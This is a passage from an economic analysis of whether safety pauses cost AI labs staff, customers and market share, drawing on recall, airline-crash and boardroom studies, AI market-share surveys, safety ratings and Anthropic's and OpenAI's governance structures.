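Anthropic's reputation among safety researchers has also weakened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture while growing to more than 5,000 people. If safety researchers stop seeing Anthropic as the careful lab, it could lose its advantage in hiring them even without a public dispute.

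### Pay, shares and startups

Rising share values can keep employees at a company regardless of its mission. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic had $500,000 of unvested shares in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. By May, those shares would have been worth roughly $1.2 million, after allowing for the new shares Anthropic had sold. A rival trying to hire her would then have had to replace the larger sum. Amodei could refuse to match outside offers partly because his employees' shares had already risen so much in value.

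Contracts can also keep people from leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Anthropic's rivals were using strict noncompete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor for a while. A high retention rate may therefore mean that people are happy, are waiting for their shares, or can't yet join a competitor.

DeepMind has lost many people for reasons other than safety. Current and former staff told Nolan that colleagues had left because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in labs about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that DeepMind's models had lost their top places in the rankings and that it was releasing them more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. Many researchers had also joined to do open-ended science and disliked being told to build products or wait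 six months to publish. Their complaint resembles Leike's about "shiny products", except that he objected on safety grounds.

More of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic than to any other company. Anthropic got a quarter of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. Others started companies. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop. David Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. With that much money available, a researcher who disagrees with her employer about safety or anything else can afford to leave.

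Anthropic's share listing will make departures from the company harder to interpret. On the day trading began, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich employees would leave. Eleven days later, the company delayed its next model. Anyone who resigns in 2027 could be unhappy about the delay or have enough money to stop working.

### Why famous resignations are a biased sample

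A company with 5,000 employees would lose 250 people a year even if annual turnover were only 5%. Coxon and Sharma became famous because they issued public warnings, so we can learn little from their cases about why most people leave.

The theory predicts that some ambitious researchers will leave after a pause for a lab that moves faster. Nobody in the table above did, but such departures would be very hard to find in the news. Someone who quits because a lab is too cautious has much less reason to announce it than someone who quits over safety concerns. Complaining publicly about safety tests would be awkward, and a new employer would prefer an announcement about an exciting opportunity.

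Money also affects who speaks out. Mills noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited until their shares vested. People who still own shares in their old lab lose money if their criticism lowers its value. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Some safety departures before then may therefore look like ordinary career moves.

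News reports also distort where researchers go. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven labs from January 2025 to August 2026, and 24 of them (59%) were to Meta. Thirteen people joined Meta in June 2025 alone, when its huge pay offers were major news. In Zeki's much larger data, Meta got only 35% of the people who left DeepMind for Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI, and Anthropic got more. The sources cover different labs and periods, so they shouldn't match exactly, but news reports alone would give the impression that Meta was winning the competition for researchers.

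## What do recalls, crashes and boardroom disputes in other industries show?

Shareholders usually lose money when a boardroom dispute becomes public or a company recalls a dangerous product. The losses are often small, and some reflect problems that existed before the news. Airline passengers have more reason to care about safety than most AI customers, yet they return within a few months of a crash. All of these studies measure what happens to companies that turn out to be unsafe or badly run, so none shows what a company loses by being more careful than its rivals.

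### News that causes a loss and news that reveals one

Suppose Oxbow, the hypothetical lab, has listed its shares. A director resigns and accuses the chief executive of hiding a problem that would wipe out a tenth of the company's value. Investors raise their estimate of the chance of such a problem from 10% to 40%. The loss they expect rises from 1% of Oxbow's value to 4%, so the shares fall by about 3%.

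The quarrel did no damage in this example. If the problem is real, shareholders would have lost the money anyway when the problem came out. The resignation would have caused a loss of its own if it had driven away customers or staff. Shares fall on the day of the news in both cases, so an event study can't show which one happened. Comparing the company's results before and after the news is more useful.

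### Directors who resign in protest

*Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) examines 52 announcements between 1990 and 2003 that directors from outside management were resigning. In half, the directors cited a conflict or another problem at the company, or gave no reason. In the other half, they said they were too busy or had personal reasons.

When a director resigned over a conflict, the company's shares fell by an abnormal 1.17% that day and 3.1% over three days. Shares didn't fall when directors said they were resigning because they were busy, so losing a director did not in itself worry investors. OpenAI was valued at $86 billion at the time of its 2023 crisis, so a 3.1% loss would have been about $2.7 billion, far too small to detect in the price of a private share sale.

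The companies' sales and operating profits had fallen in the year before the directors quit, and their accounts showed signs that managers had been inflating earnings. This suggests the resignations mostly revealed existing problems. The aftermath also suggests this, since the shares beat the market over the following six months and the companies were more likely to change their top managers. Dewally and Peck think public criticism forced boards to act, though they acknowledge that the shares may simply have rebounded after a bad spell.

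The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Stock exchanges delisted seven of the companies, all after conflict resignations, and two of the seven had filed for bankruptcy. Dewally and Peck assumed that these shares matched the market's return in months with no price, so their results leave out any further losses. The gain was also no longer statistically significant after twelve months.

*Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017) examines a larger sample of 181 disputes between 1995 and 2006 that ended with at least one director leaving. A university article about an early draft (Gerdes, *Boardroom Brawls*) reports large average falls in share price but gives no figure. The companies had also been performing poorly, and exchanges were more likely to delist them in the following year. Shares fell further when the departing director was also an executive. This result fits both explanations,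 because an executive knows more about hidden problems but is also harder to replace.

The sample is weighted towards the years after the Enron accounting scandal. Until August 2004, a US company had to disclose a dispute only if the departing director described it in a letter and asked the company to make it public. Dewally and Peck point out that more than 42% of the cases in an earlier version of Agrawal and Chen's data came from 2005 and 2006.

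Even a director's quiet departure can be a warning. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *The dark side of outside directors*, found that after an outside director left unexpectedly, companies performed worse and were more likely to correct their accounts or face lawsuits. They argue that directors leave to protect their reputations when they expect trouble.

This research is hard to apply to AI labs mainly because the boardroom disputes it covers were about different issues. Many of the directors who resigned in protest were finance professionals worried about the accounts, and shareholders want honest accounts too. But a director who resigns because a lab won't delay a profitable model is asking shareholders to give up money. Investors might sell because an accident now looks more likely, or buy because the model will go on sale on time. OpenAI was also growing very fast in 2023, unlike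 the struggling companies in these samples.

### Does a recall cost more than the repairs?

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), the best-known study of recalls, examines drugs and cars, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. It estimates that a recall reduced a company's market value by about twelve times the direct cost of the recall, such as repairing cars or destroying drugs. If repairs cost $10 million, shareholders would lose about $120 million. The other $110 million would have to come from sources such as lost sales, lawsuits and stricter regulation. Competitors' shares could fall too, perhaps because buyers and regulators suspected their products had the same faults.

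Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and corrected problems in the data. They found little evidence that the recalls had significantly hurt either the carmakers or their competitors.

Later work supports the idea that recalls cost shareholders money, but not that competitors suffer. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 US recalls across many industries between 1990 and 2014. The recalling companies' shares fell, while their rivals' shares rose briefly. The size of the effect varied by industry, so the overall average may be a poor guide to any one industry.

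Estimates also depend on the comparison researchers choose. *The Attributes of a Costly Recall* (Rupp, 2004) compared carmakers with an index of car companies and adjusted for how much investors had expected each recall. Such an index removes the effect of industry-wide news, such as a change in fuel prices. But if one company's recall makes buyers distrust all cars, the index falls too, and the comparison understates that company's loss.

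*Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2021) estimates that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a company's value. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be about $80 billion. But the estimate comes from an economic model fitted partly to Jarrell and Peltzman's twelvefold ratio, so reputation could be worth much less if Hoffer and colleagues are right about the car data.

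A recall is also an imperfect stand-in for a training pause, because the share price reflects the defect as well as the decision to act on it. Researchers can rarely compare a company that recalled a product with one that kept quiet about the same defect, because hidden defects don't enter their data.

### Voluntary and forced recalls

Recalls that companies start and recalls that regulators demand involve different defects and different companies, so comparing them doesn't by itself show whether markets reward a company for acting first. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, studied the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. The government tended to start larger recalls, involving older models and financially weak companies, while carmakers were more likely to start the less expensive ones.

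If shareholders lose more in forced recalls, it may be because those recalls are bigger and the companies weaker. A carmaker wouldn't necessarily save money by volunteering for an expensive recall. The recalls the government started also tended to involve less dangerous defects, so a forced recall doesn't necessarily mean a worse problem.

The same bias probably affects the evidence on AI. Labs choose when to pause and for how long, so they are most likely to pause when it does them little harm. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and eleven days, and its products stayed on sale throughout. They are weak evidence of how much a lab would be harmed by a six-month pause, or by one that a government ordered at a bad moment.

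### What happens to an airline after a crash

Airlines are a harder test of the theory that reputation keeps companies careful, because their customers may die in an accident. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared US airlines' passenger numbers after accidents with the numbers expected without an accident. They found little or no loss of demand before the government deregulated the industry in 1978, and only weak signs of a loss afterwards. Their data ran from 1960 to 1985, so they had few years of open competition to study.

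Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites an estimate that an airline loses 10–15% of one month's demand after a crash, or at most 1.25% of a year's traffic. The true reaction may have been somewhat stronger, because an airline that cuts fares after a crash wins back some nervous passengers. Savage also describes research on Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, where airlines lost about 22% of their monthly traffic for an average of two and a half months after a crash, equivalent to about 4.6% of a year's traffic.

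Airlines' share prices fell by a small but statistically significant amount after crashes. Moses and Savage report in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that Borenstein and Zimmerman found an average shareholder loss of $4.5 million, compared with about $40 million in lost ticket sales for an average-sized jet airline. Shareholders lose less than the airline loses in sales, partly because carrying fewer passengers lowers its costs and insurance covers most of the direct cost of an accident. Even a shareholder loss several times larger would be small compared with the harm to the people on board and their families.

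Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, agree that the stock market doesn't directly motivate airlines to be safer, but for a different reason. They found that airline shares moved a lot after accidents, and attributed this to investors using the shares for short-term trading.

Aircraft manufacturers may face a stronger penalty. Chalk's *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (1987) found that they lost an average of $21.3 million in value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He concluded that regulation and lawsuits couldn't explain the whole loss, so some of it probably came from customers. Those customers are airlines, which employ engineers and buy aircraft worth millions of dollars, so they are better placed than passengers to judge whether a fault is serious.

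### Crashes that help competitors and crashes that hurt them

A crash can send passengers to another airline or put them off flying altogether. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated these effects by measuring how much each airline's routes overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. Airlines with more overlap did better, as expected if passengers were switching to them. But crashes also hurt the industry as a whole. In Taiwan, other airlines' traffic temporarily fell by about 5%.

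The scale of the accident seems to determine which effect is larger. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rival airlines' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after major disasters.

A company's size and reputation also affect how customers respond to an accident. According to *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, which covers US airlines from 1984 to 1997, passengers didn't switch between large airlines after one of them had a crash. Instead, small airlines that weren't at fault lost passengers. After a serious accident at a leading AI lab, customers might likewise stay with the famous labs and become more wary of little-known ones.

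### Why a safer airline can't charge more

The safety records of the main US airlines are statistically indistinguishable, although Savage argues that, in theory, airlines should compete on safety. One could spend more on training and maintenance and charge nervous passengers higher fares, while another sold cheaper, riskier flights. Both would profit because they would no longer be competing for the same customers.

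Savage's main explanation is that passengers can't tell which airline is safer. Crashes are too rare to rank airlines by, their causes are often ambiguous, and even experts struggle to predict safety from maintenance and training. An airline that advertised its low crash rate might also remind people that planes crash, and so reduce demand for every airline, including itself. Regulators' minimum standards also narrow the differences in safety between airlines.

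An airline that skimps on safety, by contrast, saves money immediately and may fly for years before it has a crash. Savage notes that the temptation to do this is strongest for an airline close to bankruptcy, because it may go out of business before it faces the consequences.

AI labs are in a similar position, except that customers can see a public pause more easily than an extra maintenance check. They still can't tell whether the pause made the next model safer.

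### How AI customers differ

| Buyer | Can the buyer judge safety? | How hard is it to switch? | Who is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger | Only after rare crashes | Easy if a rival flies the route | Mostly passengers |
| Car owner | Partly, through recalls and tests | Hard until the next car | Owners, passengers and other road users |
| Chatbot subscriber | Hardly at all | Takes minutes | Users and outsiders |
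| Business that builds on a model | Everyday errors, but not rare disasters | May need weeks of testing | The business, its customers and outsiders |

Chatbot subscribers are most like airline passengers, and the airline studies suggest that any reaction from them will be brief. Businesses are less likely to leave over one piece of bad news, because switching takes work, but those that do may stay away much longer. If 1% of a lab's business revenue moved to a competitor on two-year contracts, the lab would lose the equivalent of 24% of one month's business revenue, more than the 10–15% that a US airline lost after a crash.

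Chalk's finding about aircraft manufacturers probably applies best to faults that a business customer can test for, such as a coding model that deletes files. It is less relevant to the dangers that lead labs to hold models back, because much of that harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Airline passengers returned within months even though their own lives were at risk, and AI customers have less reason to leave when the harm falls on others. Customers rushed to use OpenAI's next model soon after the Hugging Face hack, which fits that pattern.

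## Does lost business go to less cautious rivals?

Nobody has published data showing which rivals customers chose after leaving a lab that held back. Market-share figures suggest that most of them didn't move to less cautious labs. Anthropic, which has the best safety rating of the large labs, gained the most market share among businesses between 2023 and 2026, and many of its new customers also paid OpenAI. Among the less cautious labs, xAI is the most likely to have benefited. It gained business customers quickly in October 2026, just after OpenAI's second pause, though it was already growing.

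### How much does it matter where customers go?

If Oxbow, the hypothetical lab, loses 100 customers and 60 of them go to Harrow, the diversion ratio from Oxbow to Harrow is 0.6. The ratios for all rivals add up to less than 1 if some customers stop buying AI.

Suppose Oxbow has 40% of a market with three rivals. The caution scores below run from 0 to 4.3 and roughly match published ratings of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

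| Lab | Market share | Caution score |
|---|---|---|
| Oxbow | 40% | 2.7 |
| Harrow | 30% | 2.3 |
| Marlow | 20% | 2.0 |
| Vane | 10% | 0.7 |

Counting each lab in proportion to its share, the market's average caution is 2.24. Oxbow then pauses and loses 5 points of market share:

change in average = share lost × (average score of the labs that gain it − Oxbow's score)

| Where the 5 points go | Change | New average |
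|---|---|---|
| All to Harrow | 0.05 × (2.3 − 2.7) = −0.02 | 2.22 |
| All to Vane | 0.05 × (0.7 − 2.7) = −0.10 | 2.14 |
| To all three, in proportion to size | 0.05 × (1.93 − 2.7) = −0.04 | 2.20 |

Losing customers to Vane does five times as much damage as losing them to Harrow, but it still lowers the average by less than 5%.

The answer depends heavily on the scores. If Harrow is actually slightly more careful than Oxbow, with a score of 2.8, moving customers from Oxbow to Harrow raises the average score slightly. Scores may also understate the danger. If Harrow causes 1.2 times as many serious accidents per customer as Oxbow, and Vane causes ten times as many, moving a customer from Oxbow to Vane adds 45 times as many serious accidents as moving one to Harrow.

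The pause may also make Oxbow safer for the customers it keeps. A rise of 0.11 in its own score would offset a loss spread across all three rivals, and a rise of 0.29 would offset losing all 5 points to Vane.

### Can anyone tell which labs are less cautious?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most useful published rating. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protections for whistleblowers.

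| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence and counts as one of the 37 indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition whose survey it did not answer. Another indicator rewards companies for endorsing a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than careful work.

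The Future of Life Institute says it relies mainly on public information and can't verify companies' claims. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed by more than the 0.38 points between Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the autumn pauses.

The ratings are probably good enough to show that Anthropic is more cautious than xAI or DeepSeek. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. The ratings are much weaker evidence that OpenAI is less cautious than Anthropic. Both companies had weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally, and the reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" even though it had refused the Pentagon's terms.

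### Who publishes the market-share data?

Several of the publishers have a financial interest in the results. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts Anthropic well ahead in business spending on building with AI models, and Menlo invests in Anthropic. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI ahead, and a16z invests in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each survey favours a company its publisher has invested in, though the surveys cover different dates and may define spending differently.

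The expenses company Ramp has no obvious favourite among AI companies. When its data first put Anthropic ahead, its economist Ara Kharazian also published a list of reasons for pessimism about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment to an AI company during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

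| Publisher | What it measures | Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Spending on access to models | 2025 to 2026 | 27% to 31% | 40% to 55% | 21% to 9% |
| The Decoder, on a16z's survey | Spending on models | Forecast for 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| Ramp | Businesses that pay | January to October 2026 | 35.9% to 40.6% | 19.5% to 44.8% | |

Based on Menlo's figures and the safety ratings above, with every other developer scored 1, the average safety rating rose from 2.22 to 2.40 in a year. Based on the forecast in a16z's survey, it would be 2.16. Business moved towards Anthropic, the best-rated lab, on Menlo's figures, and a16z also found that Anthropic had gained more ground than any other frontier lab since May 2025.

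These changes in share are weak evidence of customers leaving. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses' total spending on AI grew from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, so more than 80% of the spending was new. A lab could lose a lot of market share without losing any customers. Google lost 12 points although it wasn't one of the labs that announced a pause that summer.

Ramp's data suggest that businesses often add a supplier and keep the old one. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both.

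Ramp's count misses customers who stay but spend less. That is a large omission, because 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, as Kharazian reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

### Who gained from the crises of 2023 and early 2026?

In November 2023, worried OpenAI customers called Anthropic, which marketed itself on safety. But SiliconANGLE's *The OpenAI meltdown* (2023) predicted that almost every competitor would benefit, including Amazon, Google, and Meta, with its open Llama 2 model.

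On Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share fell by 16 points between 2023 and 2024 and Anthropic's rose by 12. If every point had moved directly from one lab to another, at most 75% of OpenAI's loss would have gone to Anthropic, a diversion ratio of 0.75. They probably didn't all move this way, because few customers seem to have switched. In Menlo's next survey, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025).

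Safety was also a less common reason for switching than Anthropic's growth might suggest. In the 2024 survey quoted by Willison, 46% of businesses cited security and safety. A year later, 22% cited security and compliance and 61% cited performance, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. The surveys may have worded the question differently, but customers who choose Anthropic for its performance could leave for a better model from a less careful lab.

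Because of the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, but many consumers and some businesses moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Between January and April 2026, the share of businesses using Ramp that paid Anthropic rose by 14.9 percentage points, while the share that paid OpenAI fell by 3.6. Even if every business OpenAI lost had gone to Anthropic, they would account for less than a quarter of Anthropic's gain.

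Many of the others were new to AI. *The Great AI Switching*, a personal web page that uses Ramp's card data, calculates that by February 2026 only 34% of Anthropic's customers had used another supplier first, down from 78% two years earlier. First-time buyers aren't business lost by a rival, even if they choose a lab because they admire its stance.

### Who gained during the autumn pauses?

OpenAI's pauses gave Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers a chance to win its customers. xAI made the most striking gain. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay it rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October, according to Kharazian, who calls the company SpaceXAI after its owner.

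OpenAI's share held steady that month and Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points, so xAI's gain didn't come from a net loss of customers at either lab. Many businesses pay for AI by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Ramp's businesses spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than in September, but only 0.5% more on Anthropic's. If customers were moving work to xAI because OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, spending on OpenAI should have grown more slowly than spending on Anthropic.

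Kharazian attributes xAI's October gain to its coding product, its popular AI agent and its plentiful computing power. The company was already growing fast before the autumn pauses. July was its best month in a year, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Still, October's gain was more than twice July's, and OpenAI's decision to withhold a model could have contributed.

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon the same week OpenAI shelved its model, Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. But Google also limited access at first, offering Argon only to people defending against cyberattacks, so most of OpenAI's customers couldn't switch to it right away. Two weeks later, Rike and Buchanan wrote that Meta had reached the frontier with Muse Wonder, but asked whether businesses would buy it.

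On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its latest delay, OpenRouter users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter lets developers use hundreds of models through one account. The delay hadn't changed what Anthropic's customers could buy, so Google's release of Gemini 4 Neon twelve days earlier is a better explanation.

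### Why Chinese models look bigger in tokens than in dollars

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, rose from 31% to 78% of its tokens in a year, though closed models still took nearly three quarters of the spending. OpenRouter says it "isn't the whole market", and a service built around choice probably attracts customers who like to try many models. Menlo seems to have invested in OpenRouter, since it marks the company with the same asterisk it uses for Anthropic.

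A model's share of tokens can differ from its share of spending because prices differ. *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%* (Park, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5. Suppose a company sends GPT-5.5 a billion input tokens a month, for $5,000, then moves half of them to DeepSeek. DeepSeek would then process 50% of the company's tokens but receive less than 3% of its spending.

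Tokens are the better measure when the concern is accidents or misuse, because they show how much work less cautious developers' models are doing. Dollars matter more if the concern is that rivals will use the income to build stronger models, although some of the money never reaches the Chinese developer, because anyone can run an open-weight model and charge for it.

Use of Chinese models began growing before the safety conflicts of 2026. Park cites a CNBC finding that they had taken at least 30% of businesses' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, almost three weeks before President Trump banned Claude. Their average over the previous year was 11%.

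Weekly counts don't show a clear jump in Chinese models' share of tokens during OpenAI's September pause either. Their share was 48% in the week before the pause (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026) and 50% in the week after it ended (Chu, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, 2026, a report in a Chinese state newspaper). American models' share fell from 17% to 11% over the same weeks. But these counts leave more than a third of tokens unassigned to either country, so the fall may mean only that some American models dropped out of the count.

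Businesses in Ramp's data mostly used these cheaper models alongside American ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms like OpenRouter, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). They could still have moved some of their work to the cheaper models.

According to an August 2026 commentary in Fortune, Chinese developers won because their models were good and cheap, and because no American lab regularly released open-weight models of the highest quality. That was partly a commercial choice, but a lab may also keep its weights private for safety, since anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards and the lab can't take it back. Any customers a lab loses for that reason are business lost to caution, and the loss wouldn't show up in a comparison of sales before and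 after a pause.

### Can rivals catch up without taking customers?

A rival can catch up in capability even if no customers switch to it. Wedbush analyst Dan Ives expected rivals to catch up during a slowdown, and Roytburg pointed out that Z.ai had raised $5 billion the weekend Amodei called for a slowdown.

The fundraising can't have been a response to Amodei's call, because a sale of shares and bonds that large takes more than a day to arrange. But it shows that a developer with a poor safety rating could raise money to continue its work. Even so, $5 billion is less than half of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter.

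Short pauses give rivals very little time to catch up. If a company is six months behind the leader and the leader stops for two weeks, the company is still five and a half months behind. Google and Meta released strong models within two weeks of OpenAI's September pause, but they must have done most of the work before it started. Ives' argument is much stronger for a slowdown of many months that includes only the leaders.

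Holding back a finished model could even slow some rivals down. *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. A lab that relies on distillation can't copy a model it has no access to.

Lost customers and a shrinking lead can also reinforce each other. Menlo Ventures estimates business spending at $177 billion a year, so 5% of the market is worth almost $9 billion, nearly twice what Z.ai raised. If Vane won that much business from Oxbow, it could spend the money on computers and researchers. Oxbow might win the customers back with its next release, but Vane would keep the better models it had built in the meantime.

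## What can a company do to make caution cheaper?

A lab can do much more to reduce the cost of disorder than the cost of caution. Voting control and rules agreed in advance can stop an argument over a pause from becoming a fight over who runs the company, but they can't stop customers from buying a better model elsewhere. Labs can also rewrite their own promises to pause. Selling a restricted model to vetted customers probably recovers some of the lost business, but no lab has published figures showing how much.

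### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It must balance that purpose against shareholders' interests, which allows caution but doesn't require it. Its board could probably defend either delaying a model or releasing it on time in court.

The voting rules matter more. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the company divides power among five classes of shares.

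| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one jointly owned share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
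| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Public investors who objected to a delay couldn't replace the board, because the trust picks most of the directors and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on the rest. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute that majority. The aim was to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

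The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of them empty. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, says the trust would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. The trust's appointees first became a majority in April 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

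The trustees can't order a delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to appoint directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the founders could resist. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) describes the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

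The founders' protection is weakest when they disagree. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote their special share, it is cast the way the public votes. Seven founders will always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six could split three to three over a delay, and outside investors would then decide any shareholder vote on it.

The special share disappears if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks set up for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

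### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge instead of a trust. Its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. A safety and security committee of the foundation's board oversees decisions about models and can halt a release under terms that OpenAI agreed to with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

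On paper, that is a more direct check than Anthropic's trust provides. However, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board when the new structure began, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The foundation also received about 26% of the corporation, so it has more money for its charitable work if OpenAI's value rises. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have no financial stake in Anthropic.

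There is no public example of the committee stopping a release that managers wanted. OpenAI's managers seem to have decided themselves to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so that case doesn't show whether the committee could overrule them.

### What voting control can't protect

Voting control keeps cautious managers in their jobs, but their staff and customers can still leave. OpenAI's board had legal control of the company in 2023 but gave in within five days because most of the staff threatened to leave.

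Anthropic's structure gives employees a formal role too. If the trustees wanted a delay and the founders didn't, employees might help decide the outcome. Many of them own shares that would lose value if the delay hurt sales, but they might still side with the trustees, since Anthropic tries to hire people who share its values.

Large cash reserves also protect a lab from investors, because the lab doesn't need to ask them for more money. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, but he put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $80 billion a year, about as much as its run-rate revenue in October. A long fall in sales could therefore hurt Anthropic quickly, whoever held the votes.

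*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic's contracts for computing power could turn a pause into a dispute with its largest partners. A lab could reduce this risk by negotiating the right to postpone deliveries or resell capacity, though it would probably pay more for computing power.

Investors might also pay less for shares with so little influence. According to Lichtenberg, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Buyers did well despite giving up votes, perhaps because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control. But the high returns could also mean that the shares started out too cheap because investors had demanded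 a discount for their missing votes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A lab can also promise in advance to pause under certain conditions. Customers then know what to expect, and managers don't have to argue about whether to pause while a rival is launching a new model.

Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. The company wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

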